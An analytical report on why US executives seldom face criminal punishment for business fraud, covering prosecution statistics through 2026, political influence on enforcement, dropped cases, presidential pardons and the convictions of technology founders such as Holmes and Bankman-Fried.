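In 2022 an appeals court overturned both convictions because it found that the defendants' conduct was not fraud. The administrator had asked each bank for the rate at which it could borrow, a hypothetical question with more than one reasonable answer. If Deutsche Bank could have borrowed at the rate it submitted, its answer was true, whatever the reason for choosing it. The two employees who had pleaded guilty then withdrew their pleas, and the courts dismissed their cases. Buell believes the appeals court was wrong, but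 he uses the case to show that business crimes often grow out of vague rules and accepted practices, which defendants then use as their defence.

#### How far Buell's evidence reaches

Many of the defendants Buell discusses were traders, so his conclusions about senior executives are partly inference. He reasons that if prosecutors could barely prove a trader's intent, they had even less chance against the trader's superiors. That is probably right for mortgage trading between sophisticated banks, but it is less convincing for accounting fraud, where a public company makes a definite statement to its shareholders and its executives take responsibility for it. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, prosecutors persuaded senior managers to testify about private meetings and won long sentences against the chief executives of Enron and WorldCom.

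Buell also argues that prosecutors are unlikely to have spent over a decade on the weakest cases while ignoring many easy ones. But prosecutors learn how strong a case is only by investigating it, and an office with too few agents may never find the witness it needs for a conviction. The two explanations are therefore compatible. If senior executives are hard to convict, each conviction takes more staff and time, so a shortage of either will protect them more than it protects ordinary defendants.

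Buell gives a reason for caution about simply bringing more cases, which is that some theorists believe visibly failed enforcement can be worse for deterrence than no enforcement. An executive who sees a colleague tried and acquitted may conclude that the threat of prosecution is less serious than it seemed, although the years of waiting and publicity also punish the defendant.

### When the company pays for the defence

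Employees of large companies often do not pay for their own lawyers. Two civil cases in Buell's study show how this can affect the decision to go to trial. In 2010 Goldman Sachs paid $550 million to settle the SEC's claim that it had misled buyers of a mortgage-linked investment. The SEC also sued Fabrice Tourre, the 28-year-old vice president who had worked on the deal. Goldman paid for his defence, and he took the case to trial. The jury found him liable for fraud under a civil standard of proof and the court ordered him to pay $850,000, but prosecutors never charged him.

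Citigroup similarly paid $285 million to settle a claim over another mortgage-linked investment, without admitting or denying liability. It then funded the defence of Brian Stoker, the employee who had managed the deal. His lawyers argued that the buyers were expert investors who understood what they were buying, and showed the jury that Citigroup had almost $40 billion at stake on the same side of the market. The SEC needed to prove only that Stoker had been negligent, but the jury found him not liable. One juror later asked why the chief executive was not on trial.

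Few middle-ranking employees could afford such a defence themselves, and more of them would presumably settle without one. Company funding may help explain why executives' criminal cases are twice as likely to go to trial, though executives also tend to have more money of their own and more to lose from a plea. Company funding doesn't guarantee success, as Tourre's loss shows.

Many companies promise in advance to pay their directors' and officers' legal costs, partly because few people would accept such positions otherwise. The promise also protects people who turn out to be innocent. Prosecutors cannot simply tell a company to stop paying. In 2008 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of charges against 13 former partners and employees of the accounting firm KPMG because prosecutors had pressed the firm to limit what it paid toward the defendants' legal fees.

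When a company pays an executive's legal bills, another cost moves from the executive to the shareholders. An executive who expects this has less reason to fear the expense of an investigation. Prosecutors also lose some leverage, since a defendant with no legal bills can hold out longer before agreeing to testify against someone more senior.

### How many cases prosecutors bring now

Federal prosecutors bring fewer than half as many white-collar cases as they did in 1995. TRAC's yearly totals peaked at 10,909 that fiscal year and were as high as 10,162 in 2011, but fell to 4,332 in 2024. Prosecutors brought 2,008 cases in the six months to March 2026. At that rate, the full-year total would be a little over 4,000, a sixth fewer than five years earlier and half as many as 20 years earlier, according to The Economist's *There's never been a better time to commit financial fraud* (2026).

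The most recent figures do not show a steady fall. A total of just over 4,000 would be slightly above the 3,862 that TRAC had projected for fiscal 2025. But TRAC's *White Collar Crime Prosecutions for June 2026* (2026) reports that the six-month average was 18 percent lower than a year before, even though prosecutions rose sharply from May to June, when there were 428. The numbers remain close to the historic low, but a few months of higher or lower counts are weak evidence of a trend.

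White-collar crime made up 4 percent of the federal cases in TRAC's *Prosecutions for 2025*, while immigration made up 53 percent.

A narrower count gives a better idea of the risk to people in finance and large companies. In *Trends in White-Collar Crime 2025*, Hinton and Huffman (2026) found 51 financial fraud cases in 2025, the fewest in ten years, compared with a ten-year average of 73. Of these, 19 involved investment fraud, 11 securities and commodities fraud, ten corruption, six banking fraud and illicit finance, and five cryptocurrency. Three of the corruption cases concerned bribery of foreign officials, about a fifth of the yearly average between 2016 and 2020.

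The Justice Department's *Criminal Division's Fraud Section Announces Historic Year of Accomplishments* (2026) calls 2025 "record-setting" for the Fraud Section, a group of specialist prosecutors in Washington. The section charged 265 people, over 10 percent more than in 2024, and secured 235 convictions, according to the department's *Fraud Section Year In Review 2025*.

All these figures can be correct, because they count different things:

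| What the figure counts | Period | Total | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants in federal white-collar cases of every kind | October 2025 to March 2026 | 2,008 | Cases in state courts |
| Financial fraud matters brought by the Fraud Section or Manhattan prosecutors | 2025 | 51 | Health care, tax and government-programme fraud, and cases brought only by other regional offices |
| People charged by the Fraud Section | 2025 | 265 | Cases that regional offices bring alone |

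Hinton and Huffman counted each matter once, however many people prosecutors charged in it, while TRAC counted every defendant. A fraud with ten defendants would add one to Hinton and Huffman's total and ten to TRAC's. Hinton and Huffman also left out regional offices such as the one in northern California, which covers Silicon Valley, so their figures are of little use for studying technology founders.

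The department's record came mainly from health care fraud. Its Health Care Fraud Unit charged 194 of the 265 people, while the unit responsible for foreign bribery charged five. The main record was the amount defendants allegedly tried to obtain, which exceeded $16 billion, including about $15 billion in health care cases. Lawyers reviewing the figures in Reuters' *2025 DOJ Criminal Division Fraud Section year in review* (2026) thought overall activity was largely in line with 2024, when many totals were already high.

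The section also announced more than $1 billion in payments from companies, about two-thirds of it from a single agreement with Boeing. It indicted three companies, its first corporate indictments in over 15 years. But prosecutions of individuals connected with its foreign bribery and market fraud settlements have fallen markedly since 2019, according to Hinton and Huffman. That decline matters more for executives than a change in the number of companies charged.

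Like TRAC's total, the other two totals are not limited to executives. The Fraud Section's total includes doctors and pharmacists, and even the 51 financial fraud cases include small investment swindles. The totals also exclude investigations that prosecutors abandoned. *Trump's Justice Department Dropped 23,000 Criminal Investigations in Shift to Immigration* (Morales and Armstrong, 2026) reports that prosecutors dropped 23,000 investigations, into crimes of every kind, in the first six months of the president's second term.

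White-collar prosecutions fell by more than half after 2011. Changes in staffing and priorities are a more likely explanation than the difficulty of proving intent. Companies have become larger and more complex, as Buell notes, but probably not by enough to account for such a large drop. In the Fraud Section, the number of prosecutors available for traditional financial fraud fell by about a third in 2025, to 30, even as the section grew to a record size by absorbing lawyers who worked on other kinds of crime. "If you have fewer people, you can bring fewer cases," a senior federal prosecutor in Brooklyn said in Bloomberg Law's *US Prosecutor in NY Says 2025 Was ‘Reset’ for White-Collar Crime* (2025). She added that her office had since hired more staff and expected to bring more cases.

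Fewer cases may also be reaching prosecutors. The SEC, an important source of referrals, brought 22 percent fewer enforcement actions in Paul Atkins's first full fiscal year as chairman than in the year before, according to Law360's *SEC Reports Continued Decline In Enforcement Actions*. The agency says that the number of actions is an incomplete measure of how well it enforces the law. One large case can indeed matter more than 20 small ones, but an executive whose company the SEC never examines is unlikely to notice whether it brings a few large cases or many small ones.

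Some executives may still fear a level of prosecution that no longer exists. White-collar cases take about three years to reach sentencing, so most people sentenced in 2025 had entered the system under the previous administration. News of their sentences can make enforcement look stronger than it currently is. If charges increased again, sentencing news would take just as long to show it.

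## Political influence, dropped cases and pardons

Politicians set the budgets of enforcement agencies and choose the people who run them, and a president can cancel the punishment for any federal crime. An executive with money or friends in government may be able to lower the expected penalty in ways an ordinary defendant cannot. Economists have looked for signs of this in records of campaign contributions and lobbying. Since January 2025, the federal government has dropped many cases against companies, and President Trump has pardoned an unusually large number of wealthy offenders.

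### Political connections and the SEC

Correia (2014), in *Political connections and SEC enforcement*, found that companies with political connections, measured by long-term contributions and lobbying, were less likely to face SEC enforcement and received lower penalties when they did. The difference was larger when contributions went to politicians well placed to pressure the SEC. Political influence would produce this pattern, but so might good management, because a company that carefully chooses which politicians to support may also choose good lawyers and accountants.

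Lobbying may also delay the discovery of fraud. *Corporate Lobbying and Fraud Detection* (Yu and Yu, 2008) examined 205 frauds at large US companies that came to light between 1998 and 2004. The average fraud lasted 711 days before detection at companies that lobbied the federal government and 594 days at those that did not. The 117-day difference was only weakly significant, but it grew to about 300 days when Yu and Yu compared companies of similar size and valuation in the same industry. The version published in 2011 has the same main results.

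Regulators were the first to uncover 19 percent of the frauds at companies that did not lobby, but only 12 percent at companies that did. Lobbying made no significant difference to detection by journalists, employees or other watchdogs. This pattern fits political influence better than the simpler explanation that lobbying companies are complicated and their frauds are hard for anyone to spot. But regulators uncovered only 34 of the frauds, so a few cases could have changed the result.

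Companies also spent 29 percent more on lobbying in the years when they were committing fraud than in other years. They may have been buying protection, or business trouble may have led them both to lobby and to cheat. Yu and Yu studied only detected frauds, so they could not test whether lobbying helps some companies avoid detection altogether.

*Negation of Sanctions* (Fulmer, Knill and Yu, 2023) followed 522 executives whom the SEC had accused of fraud, 181 of whom also faced criminal charges. Each extra $10,000 a year in political contributions was associated with a 2.67 percent lower probability of a criminal investigation and, among executives who were criminally charged, with 89 fewer days in prison. The differences were larger for top executives, especially those with weak boards. When executives who contributed received lighter penalties, their companies tended to receive heavier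 ones, so shareholders seem to have borne part of the managers' punishment.

It seems unlikely that $10,000 in contributions alone would shorten a prison sentence by three months. Most of the effect came from contributions by company political action committees, which collect donations and pass them to candidates. A company with an active committee probably also has lobbyists, well-connected directors and expensive lawyers, and good lawyers can shorten a sentence without political help.

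Fulmer and colleagues adjusted for the size of the company, the harm from the fraud and the executive's position. They also used a 2002 law that changed the rules on campaign contributions as a natural experiment, and found similar results. However, accounting scandals and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed the enforcement of fraud laws in the same year. If those changes affected connected and unconnected executives differently, this test can't isolate the effect of the campaign law.

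*Is the SEC captured?* (Heese, Khan and Ramanna, 2017) found that politically connected companies received more comment letter reviews, in which SEC staff question a company about its public filings. Their reviews also covered more issues and involved more senior staff. The researchers consider this inconsistent with "capture", meaning that a regulator serves the companies it is supposed to police. Closer reviews might also correct problems before they become enforcement cases, which would explain part of Correia's result without any favouritism.

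Politicians may also press the SEC to go easy on a company for reasons unrelated to its donations. *Government Preferences and SEC Enforcement* (2015) argues that political influence on the agency can reflect the interests of voters. A senator might, for example, want to protect a large local employer that had never given the senator anything, and the company's executives would still benefit.

The American research mostly concerns what happens after an offence, so it cannot show whether connected executives offend more because they expect protection. A study of China by Biddle, Choi and colleagues (2023) comes closer. It found that companies with politically connected chief executives committed more frauds, were caught more slowly and received smaller penalties, as deterrence theory predicts. But dishonest executives may be more likely to seek connections. The effect may also be much smaller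 in the United States, because Chinese regulators answer to the ruling party.

### Fewer investigators for financial crime

In May 2025 the FBI ordered its agents to scale back white-collar investigations and focus on immigration, according to The Marshall Project (2025). That autumn, The Washington Post's *A quarter of FBI agents are assigned to immigration enforcement* reported that about 3,000 of the bureau's roughly 13,000 agents were working on immigration. In the largest offices, the share reached 40 percent or more.

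The Intercept's later count was higher, rising from 279 agents on immigration cases before January 2025 to more than 6,500 by September, according to The New Republic. The counts may differ because some agents divided their time between immigration and other work. The office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat who opposes the policy, says the government also diverted more than 1,700 employees of the IRS's criminal investigation branch.

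The shift was still in place in October 2026, when Lucas (2026) reported in *As Trump focuses the FBI on immigration, counterintelligence is falling behind* that the FBI's focus on immigration and violent crime was leaving other priorities understaffed.

Nguyen's study of the FBI after 2001 suggests that white-collar crime will rise most where the bureau has reassigned the most agents. The current shift could affect executives more than the earlier one, which did not reduce work on corporate fraud or affect the New York office. This time the largest offices, in cities where many banks and big companies have their headquarters, have lost the largest share of their agents. But these figures cover all agents, so the share of fraud investigators lost could be larger or smaller.

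### The closed investigations

Only a small part of the more than 23,000 criminal cases that the Justice Department closed in the first six months of Trump's second term clearly concerned business crime. ProPublica compared several categories with the same months under earlier administrations:

| Type of case | Closed in six months | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Drug offences | Nearly 5,000 | 45 percent above the average for the previous three new administrations |
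| Fraud in federal programmes or purchasing | More than 900 | About double the number under Biden or in Trump's first term |
| Union corruption and racketeering | More than 60 | 2.5 times the number in Trump's first term |
| Antitrust | More than 40 | More than double the number under the previous three new administrations |
| Foreign bribery | 25 | More than under the previous three new administrations combined |

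Nearly 11,000 of the closures came in February 2025, compared with a previous monthly record of about 6,500. That month the department gave prosecutors ten days to review every case opened before October 2022. It later said it had been cleaning up its records, including by updating the status of cases that were already closed. To the extent that this is right, the total overstates how much the risk of prosecution fell, because closing a case that nobody was working on does not reduce that risk.

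Record-keeping doesn't explain all the closures, though. Prosecutors cited "prioritization of federal resources and interests" when they dropped some cases. One involved a mortgage lender that state regulators had accused of defrauding a federal housing agency, and another involved a car manufacturer that had itself reported possible foreign bribery. The department dropped many old fraud cases but kept bringing new ones, and said it charged slightly more people with fraud in 2025 than in 2024.

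Other executives rarely hear about a closed investigation, because the department usually publishes only summary figures, so the closures probably reduced the real chance of prosecution more than the chance executives perceived. Public announcements are more likely to change behaviour. In February 2025, for example, Trump ordered a pause in new investigations under the law against bribing foreign officials, and any company with business abroad would have heard of it.

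People in an industry may also notice when enforcement stops. Grady O'Malley, a retired prosecutor and Trump supporter who had opened most of the New Jersey union cases that were later closed, told ProPublica that the unions "have every reason to believe no one is looking". He was describing what he expected rather than a measured rise in corruption.

A declination is not an acquittal, so a later administration can still bring charges within the legal time limit, which is five years for most federal crimes. Many of the closed cases date from before October 2022, so the limit has often passed or soon will. People who offended more recently have less reason to feel safe. Houser (2026), in *What Congress Needs to Ask About the Investigations That Went Dark*, points out that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and from January can demand records and testimony. Congress can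 publicise the dropped cases, although it cannot prosecute anyone.

### Halted actions against technology companies

Technology companies have also benefited from the retreat. According to Public Citizen's *Deleting Tech Enforcement*, at least 104 of them faced at least 142 federal investigations or enforcement actions when Trump returned to office. Within six months, the government had withdrawn 38 of these and halted nine. Nearly half of those 47 were against cryptocurrency companies.

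Alongside these figures, Public Citizen reports that technology companies, their executives and their investors spent $1.2 billion on political influence during and after the 2024 elections. The total includes $863 million in political spending ($352 million of it from Elon Musk), $222 million in payments to Trump's businesses, $76 million in lobbying and $25 million for Trump's inauguration.

Public Citizen is a progressive advocacy group that favours strict enforcement, and its count is broad. Most of the 47 actions were civil and came from agencies that cannot prosecute, such as the SEC and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. About six appear to have been criminal, and two of those ended with pardons after a conviction or guilty plea. The list also counts two merger disputes twice, once for each company.

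Public Citizen acknowledges that an investigation is not proof of wrongdoing. Agencies can also restart cases they have paused, according to Axios' *Dozens of companies get a pass from Trump administration, study finds* (2025).

Public Citizen's *Canceled Corporate Enforcement*, a January 2026 count covering all industries, found that 55 of the 166 companies with cancelled or frozen cases, or a third, had ties to the administration, such as donations or allied lobbyists. These figures do not show that donations caused the government to drop particular cases, and they mean little without the share of companies with such ties among those whose cases continued. If that share were also a third, the ties would seem to have made no difference.

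Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million towards the inauguration, but the government's antitrust suits against both were still continuing at the time of the 2025 count. The consumer bureau, by contrast, froze all its investigations and cases at once, which helped companies whether or not they had donated.

A change in policy towards the whole industry probably explains many of the dropped cryptocurrency cases better than individual favours. Trump's appointees opposed using lawsuits to set rules for the industry, and the agencies withdrew suits against both large and small companies. Political influence is still possible, because an industry that helps elect a sympathetic president can benefit without asking for help with each case.

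The January report also estimates that at least 18 companies avoided $3.1 billion in penalties. More than half of that total is the difference between the $1.95 billion the SEC sought from the cryptocurrency company Ripple and the $125 million it settled for. The amount a regulator seeks doesn't reliably predict what a court would have ordered, so the true saving may be much smaller.

Whatever the reason for each decision, the dropped cases give other companies a reason to delay. Companies that settled quickly under Biden had to pay, while some that kept fighting had their cases dropped. Fulmer and colleagues found a similar advantage in earlier years. Cases against executives who made political contributions took longer to resolve, and the SEC often closes slow cases with reduced penalties or none.

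### Clemency for business offenders

By January 20, 2026, Trump had pardoned 87 people and one company in his second term, not counting mass pardons such as the one for about 1,500 people convicted over the attack on the Capitol. *Trump's pardons forgive financial crimes that came with hundreds of millions* (Auston-Babcock and Shannon, 2026), an NBC News analysis, found that more than half of these 88 pardons were for white-collar offences. About half of the recipients were business executives or politicians, including Changpeng Zhao, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and Trevor Milton, founder of the truck maker Nikola.

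Courts had ordered the recipients to pay far more than those whom other recent presidents pardoned:

| President | Fines and restitution owed by people and companies he pardoned |
|---|---|
| Obama, eight years | $2.5 million |
| Trump, first term | More than $276 million |
| Biden, four years | Just under $700,000 |
| Trump, first year of second term | More than $298 million |

Four cases account for more than four-fifths of the last figure, so the total reflects a few very large penalties more than the typical recipient's. But the number of recipients with large penalties also rose. In one year, Trump pardoned 23 people who owed more than $100,000, compared with three in Obama's eight years and two in Biden's four.

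House Judiciary Democrats, Trump's political opponents, put the amount forgiven much higher, at nearly $1.7 billion. Their figure covers a longer period and includes forfeitures, gains that a court orders an offender to give up. It may also include the nearly $700 million in restitution that prosecutors wanted from Milton, which no judge had yet ordered when Trump pardoned him. It is also unclear how much of these sums the offenders would have paid.

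The Democrats also say that no president had granted clemency to a company before HDR Global Trading, the company behind the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. HDR had pleaded guilty to breaking an anti-money-laundering law and received a $100 million fine and two years of probation. A pardon can remove almost all of a company's formal punishment.

The White House says it is correcting injustice. Karoline Leavitt, the press secretary, told reporters that Trump was most interested in people who had been "overprosecuted by a weaponized DOJ" under Biden, and that government lawyers review every request thoroughly. Some prosecutions are excessive, and one purpose of clemency is to correct them.

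But this explanation does not fit all the cases. ProPublica found more than a dozen that Trump's own Justice Department had investigated or prosecuted during his first term. In one of them, a jury convicted the financier Devon Archer in 2018 over a $60 million fraud against a Native American tribal entity. When a judge set the verdict aside, Trump's Justice Department appealed and won. Trump pardoned Archer in 2025, after Archer testified to Congress about Biden's son Hunter.

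Other presidents have also granted clemency to people close to them. Biden pardoned his son Hunter and gave other relatives and several officials pre-emptive pardons, which cover offences that have not been charged. According to ProPublica, Bill Clinton was the last president before Trump to undo his own administration's prosecutions on such a scale. Compared with other presidencies since Obama's, Trump's second term stands out for the number of business offenders pardoned and the size of their penalties.

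### How clemency changes the expected penalty

A pardon after conviction reduces the severity of punishment. In the earlier example, an executive faced a 5.3 percent chance of a five-year sentence, or 3.2 expected months in prison. If a convicted executive had a 30 percent chance of a pardon before going to prison, the expected penalty would fall to 2.2 months. Cutting the chance of detection from 33 to 23 percent would have the same effect.

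Clemency removes less of the penalty if disgrace is a large part of it. An executive who is pardoned has usually already been through an investigation and a public conviction, and perhaps lost a job. If disgrace is as bad as the prison sentence and a pardon does nothing to repair it, the same 30 percent chance of a pardon reduces the total expected penalty by only 15 percent. A pardon might repair some of the disgrace, though, by supporting the claim that the prosecution was unfair.

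Canceling unpaid restitution can matter more than canceling a prison sentence, because it lets a pardoned offender keep some of the profits of the fraud. Money already paid is harder for the offender to recover. House Judiciary Democrats report that a federal court refused to return $2 million that one fraudster had paid before receiving clemency. A defendant who hopes for a pardon therefore has a reason to pay victims as slowly as possible.

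Pardons can also come before a conviction, which lowers the certainty of punishment as well as its severity. In July 2025, prosecutors charged Timothy Leiweke, an arena developer, with rigging a bid. Trump pardoned him that December, before trial, so no court has decided whether he was guilty.

Most offenders cannot count on a dropped case or a pardon. Nearly 14,000 applications for clemency were pending in 2026, according to House Judiciary Democrats. The Justice Department's usual standards require applicants to wait five years, accept responsibility and show that they have reformed. People with access can bypass that process. The Democrats cite a Reuters investigation that identified 290 people who had lobbied or spoken up for 197 successful requests. Reuters also found that well-connected intermediaries charged up to $2 million.

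Paul Walczak, a former nursing-home executive who had pleaded guilty to tax crimes, applied directly to the White House for a pardon. In April 2025, his mother attended a fundraising dinner for Trump that cost $1 million a head. Trump pardoned Walczak later that month, 12 days after a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison. The timing does not prove that the donation bought the pardon, but other wealthy defendants may well conclude that money improves their chances of getting one.

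Access doesn't always depend on loyalty. Trump pardoned P.G. Sittenfeld, a Democratic politician convicted by a jury of bribery and attempted extortion, even though Sittenfeld had called him a demagogue. But Sittenfeld's lawyers had held senior posts in Trump's administrations.

An executive considering an offence has less reason to count on clemency than one who has already been caught. In the cases that Fulmer and colleagues studied, the fraud lasted 3.3 years on average, the SEC took another 3.4 years to file a complaint, and the case took 1.4 more years to resolve. That is about eight years in total, or two presidential terms. An executive who begins a fraud in late 2026 will probably need clemency from a president who has not yet been elected. Trump's pardons therefore protect people who have already offended more than people who are considering it, and they weaken deterrence in the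 longer run only if executives expect later presidents to do the same.

A pre-emptive pardon can overcome this difficulty. An executive close to the current president could hope for a pardon at the end of the term, covering undiscovered crimes. It would not protect the executive from state charges, or from federal charges for later conduct.

Clemency may also affect what recipients do next. After the Italian pardon of 2006, former prisoners who had more of their old sentence left to serve if they reoffended were less likely to return to prison. Recipients of a full presidential pardon do not face that threat.

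In January 2021, Trump commuted Eliyahu Weinstein's 24-year sentence for fraud. In 2025, a jury convicted Weinstein of a new fraud that he had begun soon after his release. But he had committed one of his earlier frauds while awaiting trial for another, so he might have offended again whenever he got out. The commutation released him from prison early, which made it easier for him to offend, but one case is not enough to tell whether it also made him less afraid of punishment. To measure that, researchers would have to compare people who received clemency with similar offenders who asked for it and were refused.

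## Technology executives who were investigated or prosecuted

Since 2022, US courts have convicted enough well-known technology executives to clearly warn any founder tempted to lie. The six people in the table worked in different businesses. Theranos offered blood tests, FTX and Binance were cryptocurrency exchanges, Nikola developed electric and hydrogen trucks, Frank helped students apply for financial aid, and Uber runs a ride-hailing service. All except Joe Sullivan, Uber's head of security, founded or co-founded their company.

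| Executive | Conduct | Conviction | Years from start of conduct to conviction | Sentence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Holmes, Theranos | Lied to investors about its blood tests, 2010–2015 | Wire fraud and conspiracy, January 2022 | About 12 | 11¼ years, later cut by one year | In prison |
| Sam Bankman-Fried, FTX | Took customers' money and deceived investors and lenders, 2019–2022 | Fraud and conspiracy, November 2023 | About 4 | 25 years | In prison |
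| Changpeng Zhao, Binance | Failed to maintain effective controls on money laundering, 2017–2022 | Guilty plea, November 2023 | About 6 | 4 months | Served the sentence, pardoned October 2025 |
| Trevor Milton, Nikola | Misled investors about its trucks, 2019–2020 | Securities and wire fraud, October 2022 | About 3 | 4 years | Pardoned March 2025, before going to prison |
| Charlie Javice, Frank | Invented customers in order to sell the company, 2021 | Fraud and conspiracy, March 2025 | About 4 | Just over 7 years | Appealed |
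| Joe Sullivan, Uber | Hid a data breach from a regulator, 2016–2017 | Obstruction and concealing a felony, October 2022 | About 6 | 3 years' probation | Lost his appeal in March 2025 |

The delay runs from the start of the offence because that is how far off punishment was when the person decided to offend. Once an offence came to light, the speed of prosecution depended heavily on the evidence. FTX collapsed in November 2022, leaving customers, investors and lenders more than $11 billion short (Neumeister, 2026, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*). Prosecutors charged FTX's co-founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, a month later, and a jury convicted him within a year of the collapse. Three of his former deputies had pleaded guilty and testified that he told them to use customers' money to cover losses at his hedge fund (Reuters, 2026, *Sam Bankman-Fried loses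 bid to overturn crypto fraud conviction*).

Holmes was convicted more than six years after *The Wall Street Journal* first questioned Theranos's technology in 2015, partly because the pandemic and her pregnancy postponed the trial. Both defendants could pay for experienced lawyers, so money alone does not explain why her case took so much longer.

The sentences ranged from probation to 25 years, and three of the six people spent four months or less in prison. Long sentences can also be reduced. In March 2026, a judge took a year off Holmes's term under a 2023 change to the sentencing guidelines for first-time offenders (Bloomberg Law, *Elizabeth Holmes Gets a Year Knocked Off Her Prison Term*, 2026). She is due to move to a halfway house, a supervised residence for people nearing release, on August 23, 2027 (WPXI, *Theranos founder Elizabeth Holmes will transfer to halfway house in 2027*,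 2026). By then she will have spent about four years and three months in prison, well under half of her original sentence.

Holmes has also asked for clemency. The Standard's *Theranos founder Elizabeth Holmes asks Trump to commute her prison sentence* reported that her request was still pending when she had nearly six years left to serve. Munis (2026), in *Trump has granted clemency to several high-profile white-collar fraudsters*, considered whether she might be the next to receive it.

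The trial judge denied Bankman-Fried a new trial in April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Sam Bankman-Fried’s Motion for New Trial Rejected by US Judge* (2026), and an appeals court upheld his conviction in June. Trump has said he does not intend to pardon him, according to the Washington Examiner's *Appeals court upholds fraud conviction of Sam Bankman-Fried* (2026). Bankman-Fried is due for release in 2044.

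### Deceived investors and failing companies

Holmes, Milton and Javice each deceived people who were putting money into a young company that could not deliver what they had promised. Javice's victim was JPMorgan, which bought her company, Frank, for $175 million in 2021, believing that it had more than four million customers. It had fewer than 300,000. The bank became suspicious when most of its marketing emails to the supposed customers failed to arrive.

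The purchase agreement covered the legal costs of Frank's executives, so JPMorgan then had to pay for the defence of Javice, who had deceived it. JPMorgan said it had spent more than $100 million on lawyers for her and her co-defendant. The jury convicted both. An expensive defence can delay a case and challenge every part of it, but it may not help much when prosecutors have a false customer list and a witness whom the defendant asked to help create it.

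FTX fits the pattern less well. According to Neumeister, the judge put customers' losses at about $8 billion, investors' at $1.7 billion and lenders' at $1.3 billion. Customers therefore bore almost three-quarters of the losses. But FTX had also failed, which made the losses impossible to hide.

Holmes's trial allows an unusually close comparison between harm to investors and harm to users, because one jury considered both. It convicted her on four counts concerning investors, acquitted her on four concerning patients and could not agree on three more concerning investors. This may be because she had spoken to investors herself, while few patients had dealt with her. Yet a different jury convicted her former deputy, Ramesh Balwani, on all 12 counts, including those concerning patients. Prosecutors can therefore win such charges, though it seems to be harder when the executive has had little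 direct contact with the people harmed.

Investor cases are also easier to prove. An investor can often produce the false statement, show who made it and say how much money it cost. A person harmed by an app or a website may have suffered for several reasons, and may never have heard from the chief executive.

Financial failure also helps prosecutors because people start looking for missing money, new managers may hand over the company's records, and employees have less reason to stay loyal. If fraud comes to light mainly when a company fails, a founder who expects to succeed has little reason to fear punishment. The founder may believe that the technology will work, or the money will return, before anyone checks, and so see even a severe sentence as irrelevant.

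Profitable investments do not legally excuse a founder's fraud. The technology writer Molly White explains that FTX's stake in the AI company Anthropic became very valuable after FTX collapsed and helped repay customers. Sam Bankman-Fried, FTX's founder, argued on appeal that his investments were sound. White thinks this argument failed partly because of *Kousisis v. United States*, a 2025 Supreme Court decision on what counts as fraud. But if the stake had gained its value before customers rushed to withdraw their funds, the fraud might have gone undiscovered.

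### Convictions at large and profitable companies

Sullivan's conviction did involve a large company and harm to its users. In 2016, hackers took data on 57 million Uber riders and drivers. Sullivan arranged to pay them $100,000 and had them sign agreements to keep quiet. The Federal Trade Commission was already investigating Uber over an earlier breach, and the jury convicted Sullivan of hiding the new one from the commission, not of failing to protect the data. Uber obtained a non-prosecution agreement, and prosecutors did not charge its chief executive at the time.

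The judge did not send Sullivan to prison but warned that defendants in similar cases should expect prison time. It is hard to test whether his conviction made other companies report breaches more honestly, because in 2023 the SEC began requiring public companies to disclose a serious cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it was material, meaning important to investors. Any faster disclosure since then could be an effect of the rule, the conviction or both.

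Binance is a clearer exception to the idea that prosecutors pursue only failures, because it was the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange and stayed in business. The company pleaded guilty and agreed to pay about $4.3 billion. Changpeng Zhao resigned as chief executive and paid a $50 million fine for running the exchange without proper safeguards against criminals, not for stealing from its customers. Prosecutors had asked for three years in prison, but the judge gave him four months, and he kept a fortune of many billions of dollars.

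The executives of a profitable website can also face charges over what its users do. Carl Ferrer, chief executive of the classified-advertising site Backpage, pleaded guilty in 2018 to conspiracy to facilitate prostitution and launder money. In 2010, an Italian court gave three Google executives suspended six-month sentences for violating privacy law because a user had uploaded a video of a disabled boy being bullied. The executives had a strong argument that they knew nothing about the video. An appeals court overturned their convictions in 2012.

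Prosecutors can also use export-control law to charge people in a thriving industry. In March 2026, US prosecutors brought charges over exports of servers used for AI. Export controls protect national security rather than investors, so an exporter can break them while telling its shareholders the truth and making a large profit. The charges are unproven, but they show that people connected with a company's business can face prosecution even if the company has not collapsed. Customs and shipping records can expose an illegal export while sales are still rising.

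Only three of the six convictions clearly concern people who misled investors or a buyer about a young company. Bankman-Fried mainly harmed customers, and Zhao and Sullivan worked for companies that survived. But none of the six went to prison for harming users through the ordinary operation of a large, solvent company.

That gap may reflect the limits of criminal law rather than prosecutors' fear of large companies. US criminal law has few offences that cover a harmful product design, and the threat of prosecution cannot deter conduct that the criminal law allows. Most complaints about social media or data collection lead to civil cases against the company. Section 230, a federal law, protects online platforms from most civil claims over what their users post, but not from federal criminal charges.

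### Elon Musk's cases in the United States

Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, has dealt with regulators and investigators for years without a criminal conviction. He may not have committed a crime, the evidence may be too weak, or prosecutors may have decided that a case was not worth bringing. The public record of his cases cannot show which of these explanations is right.

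In August 2018, Musk posted that he was considering taking Tesla private at $420 a share and had "funding secured". The SEC sued him for misleading investors. He and Tesla each agreed to pay $20 million, without admitting or denying the allegations, and he stepped down as chairman for at least three years. Tesla also had to supervise some of his public statements. Musk has maintained that he believed the funding was secure and that he felt forced to settle for Tesla's sake. In 2023, a civil jury found him not liable to shareholders who had sued over the posts.

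The settlement did not obviously make Musk more cautious. When someone asked him about the post that had cost him $20 million, he replied, "Worth it", though he may have been joking. The fine was about a thousandth of his wealth at the time. In 2019, the SEC asked a court to hold him in contempt over a post about Tesla's production, and they then agreed on a more detailed list of topics he needed a lawyer's approval to post about. Losing the chairmanship probably hurt him more than the fine, but he remained chief executive.

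The SEC sued Musk again in January 2025 over his purchases of shares in Twitter, now called X. Investors who acquire more than 5 percent of a public company must disclose their stake. The SEC alleged that Musk disclosed his 11 days late in 2022 and saved at least $150 million by buying more shares before the news raised their price. His lawyers said that the delay was inadvertent and accused the agency of targeting him. A judge approved a $1.5 million settlement in July 2026 but expressed reservations about it.

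If the SEC was right about the savings, the settlement took back only 1 percent of them, so even an executive certain of being caught would have had a financial reason to disclose late. If Musk was right that the delay was a mistake, he made no calculated decision that a larger penalty could have deterred. The case settled without a trial, so no court decided whether the delay was a mistake.

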